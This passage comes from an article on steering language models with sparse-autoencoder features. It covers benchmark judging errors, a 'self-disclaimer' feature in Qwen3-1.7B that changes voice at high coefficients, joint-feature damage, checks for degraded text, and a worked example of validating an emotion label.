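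The reason these features did so much better is not entirely clear. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. The chosen features beat randomly chosen ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from picking better features rather than from relabeling them. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength separately for each concept, so a shared strength can't explain the difference.

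The benchmark's judge is another source of error. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this 1.5 out of 2. Amplifying a "training" feature filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), but the judge scored it zero on whether it included the concept. Such a judge could give an emotion feature a high score for adding "I feel so sad" to an unrelated answer and a low one for producing a subtle scene of grief.

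Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking labels than for controlling a product. They also failed to steer the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B well with *Llama Scope* SAEs, which is a reason to replicate the Llama emotion catalogue. Steering can now compete with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a score of 1.120 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting, but its method learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and doesn't depend on SAE features.

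AxBench doesn't report a separate score for emotions. For sentiment, *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) reports better results from SAE steering, at least in GPT-2 small, where 98.4% of the continuations of negative prompts became positive at the lowest of three strengths. The highest strength added less than one percentage point but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, from 34 to 126. In Gemma 2 2B, steering raised the share of positive continuations only from 41% to 59%.

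### A disclaimer feature with a second voice

Most of these studies summarize the effects of steering at one chosen strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a few features over a wide range of strengths, alone and in combination. The features concern philosophy of mind, wonder at the cosmos, and how a model describes itself. None represents a named emotion, but a feature that affects whether a model denies having feelings could easily be mistaken for an emotion feature.

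They gave small chat models questions such as "What fascinates you?" and practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe. They looked for features that were more active on the typical introspective answers than on other answers. In Qwen3-1.7B, one of these features fired on passages such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", and they labeled it "AI self-disclaimer".

They steered with this feature while asking the model eight questions about its identity, collecting 96 answers at each coefficient. The activations at this layer have an average length of about 1,577, so a coefficient of 1,000 is a very large change.

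| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers with intact text | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Answers caught by a standard loop detector | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

The rate of disclaimers fell both when the feature was amplified and when it was suppressed. If the feature caused disclaimers, amplifying it should have produced more of them. At +500, the model often answered in a contemplative voice, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection" when asked whether it was sentient. At +1,000, it repeated contemplative phrases in a loop.

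Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes how the feature behaves near its usual strength, and that the same direction has a different effect at strengths further from it. The drop from 87.5% to 0% in Qwen is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because at a steering strength of +500 only 12 of the 96 answers were intact and most of the others repeated phrases.

The original label may also have been wrong. Two language models labeled the feature again from four of its top passages, without knowing its history. Both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. That label makes the contemplative voice produced by steering much less surprising. Two more labelers, given the steered texts, described contemplation applied to any topic, including recipes and flat tires. Steering showed how wide a range of topics the voice appears in, but a more careful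 reading of the passages would have predicted the voice itself.

The second voice was clearer in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting a similar feature with a coefficient of −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written mainly as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed as varied as normal. The answers that still had disclaimers also used "we", so the new voice did not fully replace the old one. SAE features never have negative activations, so a label based on the passages that activate a feature was never meant to describe the effect of subtracting its direction.

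Amplifying another Qwen feature, labeled "humans creating art", raised the share of answers containing philosophical words from 50% to 98.6% at +500. Amplifying a feature for metaphysical questions to +1,000 lowered the share to 1.4%, but 88.9% of the answers at that strength were word loops or nonsense, so the drop doesn't show that the feature had lost its effect. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other convincing case of a second voice. This is weak evidence of how common such cases are, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths where a new voice might appear.

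### Steering several features at once

Features can also compensate for one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the disclaimer, philosophy and wonder directions together in Qwen, each with a coefficient of −500. Some of the resulting recipes kept their layout but lost their content. One, headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", listed tomato with the meaningless quantity "Vc. 100+". Subtracting only one of the directions at −500 left the recipes usable.

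Steering with three directions together changes the activations more than steering with one. The sum of the three has a length of 1.91, so the joint coefficient of −500 moved the activations by about 955. To separate the effect of size from that of direction, the researchers also steered with 50 random directions at −1,000, which changed the length and angle of the activations by nearly the same amount. A detector for invented codes and quantities flagged 7 of 72 texts under joint steering and 6 of 2,400 under random steering. It flagged none of the 360 texts from five other sets of three features matched for size. Those sets damaged the text in other ways, and between 8% and 54% of their texts were degenerate.

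Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen infer from this that the three features are jointly necessary for filling a text with sensible content. Seven flagged texts are weak evidence for such a broad claim. In Llama, with changes of the same size, subtracting three features damaged 20.8% of practical answers and subtracting one damaged 12.5%. With only 24 answers each, that difference is too small to be meaningful. None of the 120 answers with random directions were damaged. The safer conclusion is that real feature directions can do more harm than random ones of the same size.

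A test of a sadness feature therefore needs two kinds of control. Random directions show the effect of any disturbance of the same size, and unrelated features from the same SAE show the effect of amplifying any real feature. Both controls also damage the output; in Qwen, random directions alone reduced the variety of words by a third.

### Why degraded text passes the usual checks

The standard loop detector in the table flags a word repeated at least six times in a row, a long run of one character, or a very short answer. It misses text that repeats whole phrases, such as "I ponder on the nature of self-examination". At +500, it flagged none of the answers steered with the disclaimer feature, although they had less than half the normal variety of words.

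Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. This can favor repetitive text over a coherent change of voice, because repeated phrases are easier to predict. One feature in Qwen produced strings of separate words and commas that were only 1.3 times as surprising as normal text. The contemplative answers were 6.8 times as surprising and would have failed the check.

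Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead divide the number of different words in a text by its total number of words and compare this ratio with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts. They count a text as intact if the ratio is high enough and no five-word phrase repeats. They haven't calibrated these thresholds against human judgments, but the measure would still help with the emotion catalogue, where a jury classified incoherent text as "confusion".

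### Checks for an emotion label

Together, these studies suggest five checks, each aimed at a different error:

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Run the feature on emotional texts without emotion words, and on matched neutral texts | The feature detects a word, or only one kind of situation |
| Sweep the coefficient and measure the variety of words at each value | The effect appears only in broken text, or changes with strength |
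| Repeat the test with random directions and unrelated features of the same size | Any disturbance of that size would produce the result |
| Have judges read shuffled texts without knowing the label, and offer "none of these" | The judges find the emotion because they expect it or have no better option |
| Ablate the feature on ordinary text as well as amplifying it | The direction can produce the emotion, but the model doesn't normally use it that way |

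To see how the checks work together, suppose a feature activates most strongly on passages about people crying at funerals, and a language model has labeled it "sadness".

The researchers first run the feature on 40 accounts of sad events that contain no emotion words. It fires on 18 of 20 accounts of deaths and breakups, but only 2 of 20 about homesickness and failed exams. It also fires on 1 of 40 neutral texts. The feature can fire without emotion words, but "losing someone" describes it better than "sadness". Absorption, where a narrower feature fires in place of a broader one, could explain the gap, so the researchers also check whether a narrower feature fires on homesickness.

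Next, they steer the model while it writes 50 scenes about a person waiting for a train. They set the steering strengths as fractions of the activation vectors' average length. Judges who don't know the feature's label sort the shuffled scenes by main emotional tone.

| Strength | 0 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 10%, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 2 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 3 |
| Comforting | 3 | 18 | 34 | 6 | 4 |
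| Neither | 45 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 43 |
| Intact text | 49 | 48 | 45 | 4 | 46 |

At 10% strength, where the text is still good, the main effect is comfort. Unrelated features at the same strength give about the same counts as the random directions, so the comfort is specific to this feature. The judges would have missed the comfort if they had only answered whether each scene was sad. A single test at 20% would have seemed to confirm the original label, with 36 sad scenes out of 50, but only 4 of the 50 texts are intact at that strength, and the others mostly repeat "so sorry for your loss".

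Finally, the researchers ablate the feature while the model replies to 50 users who have lost a relative. The number of replies offering condolences falls from 46 to 21, whereas ablating unrelated features that are equally active lowers it only to 44. When asked how the user feels, the model still answers "sad" in 47 cases, down from 48. Other features may carry that information too, so the researchers would have to ablate several together before concluding that this one plays no part in recognizing sadness. The label should now include both that the feature fires when someone has lost a person close to them and that it makes the model's writing more comforting.
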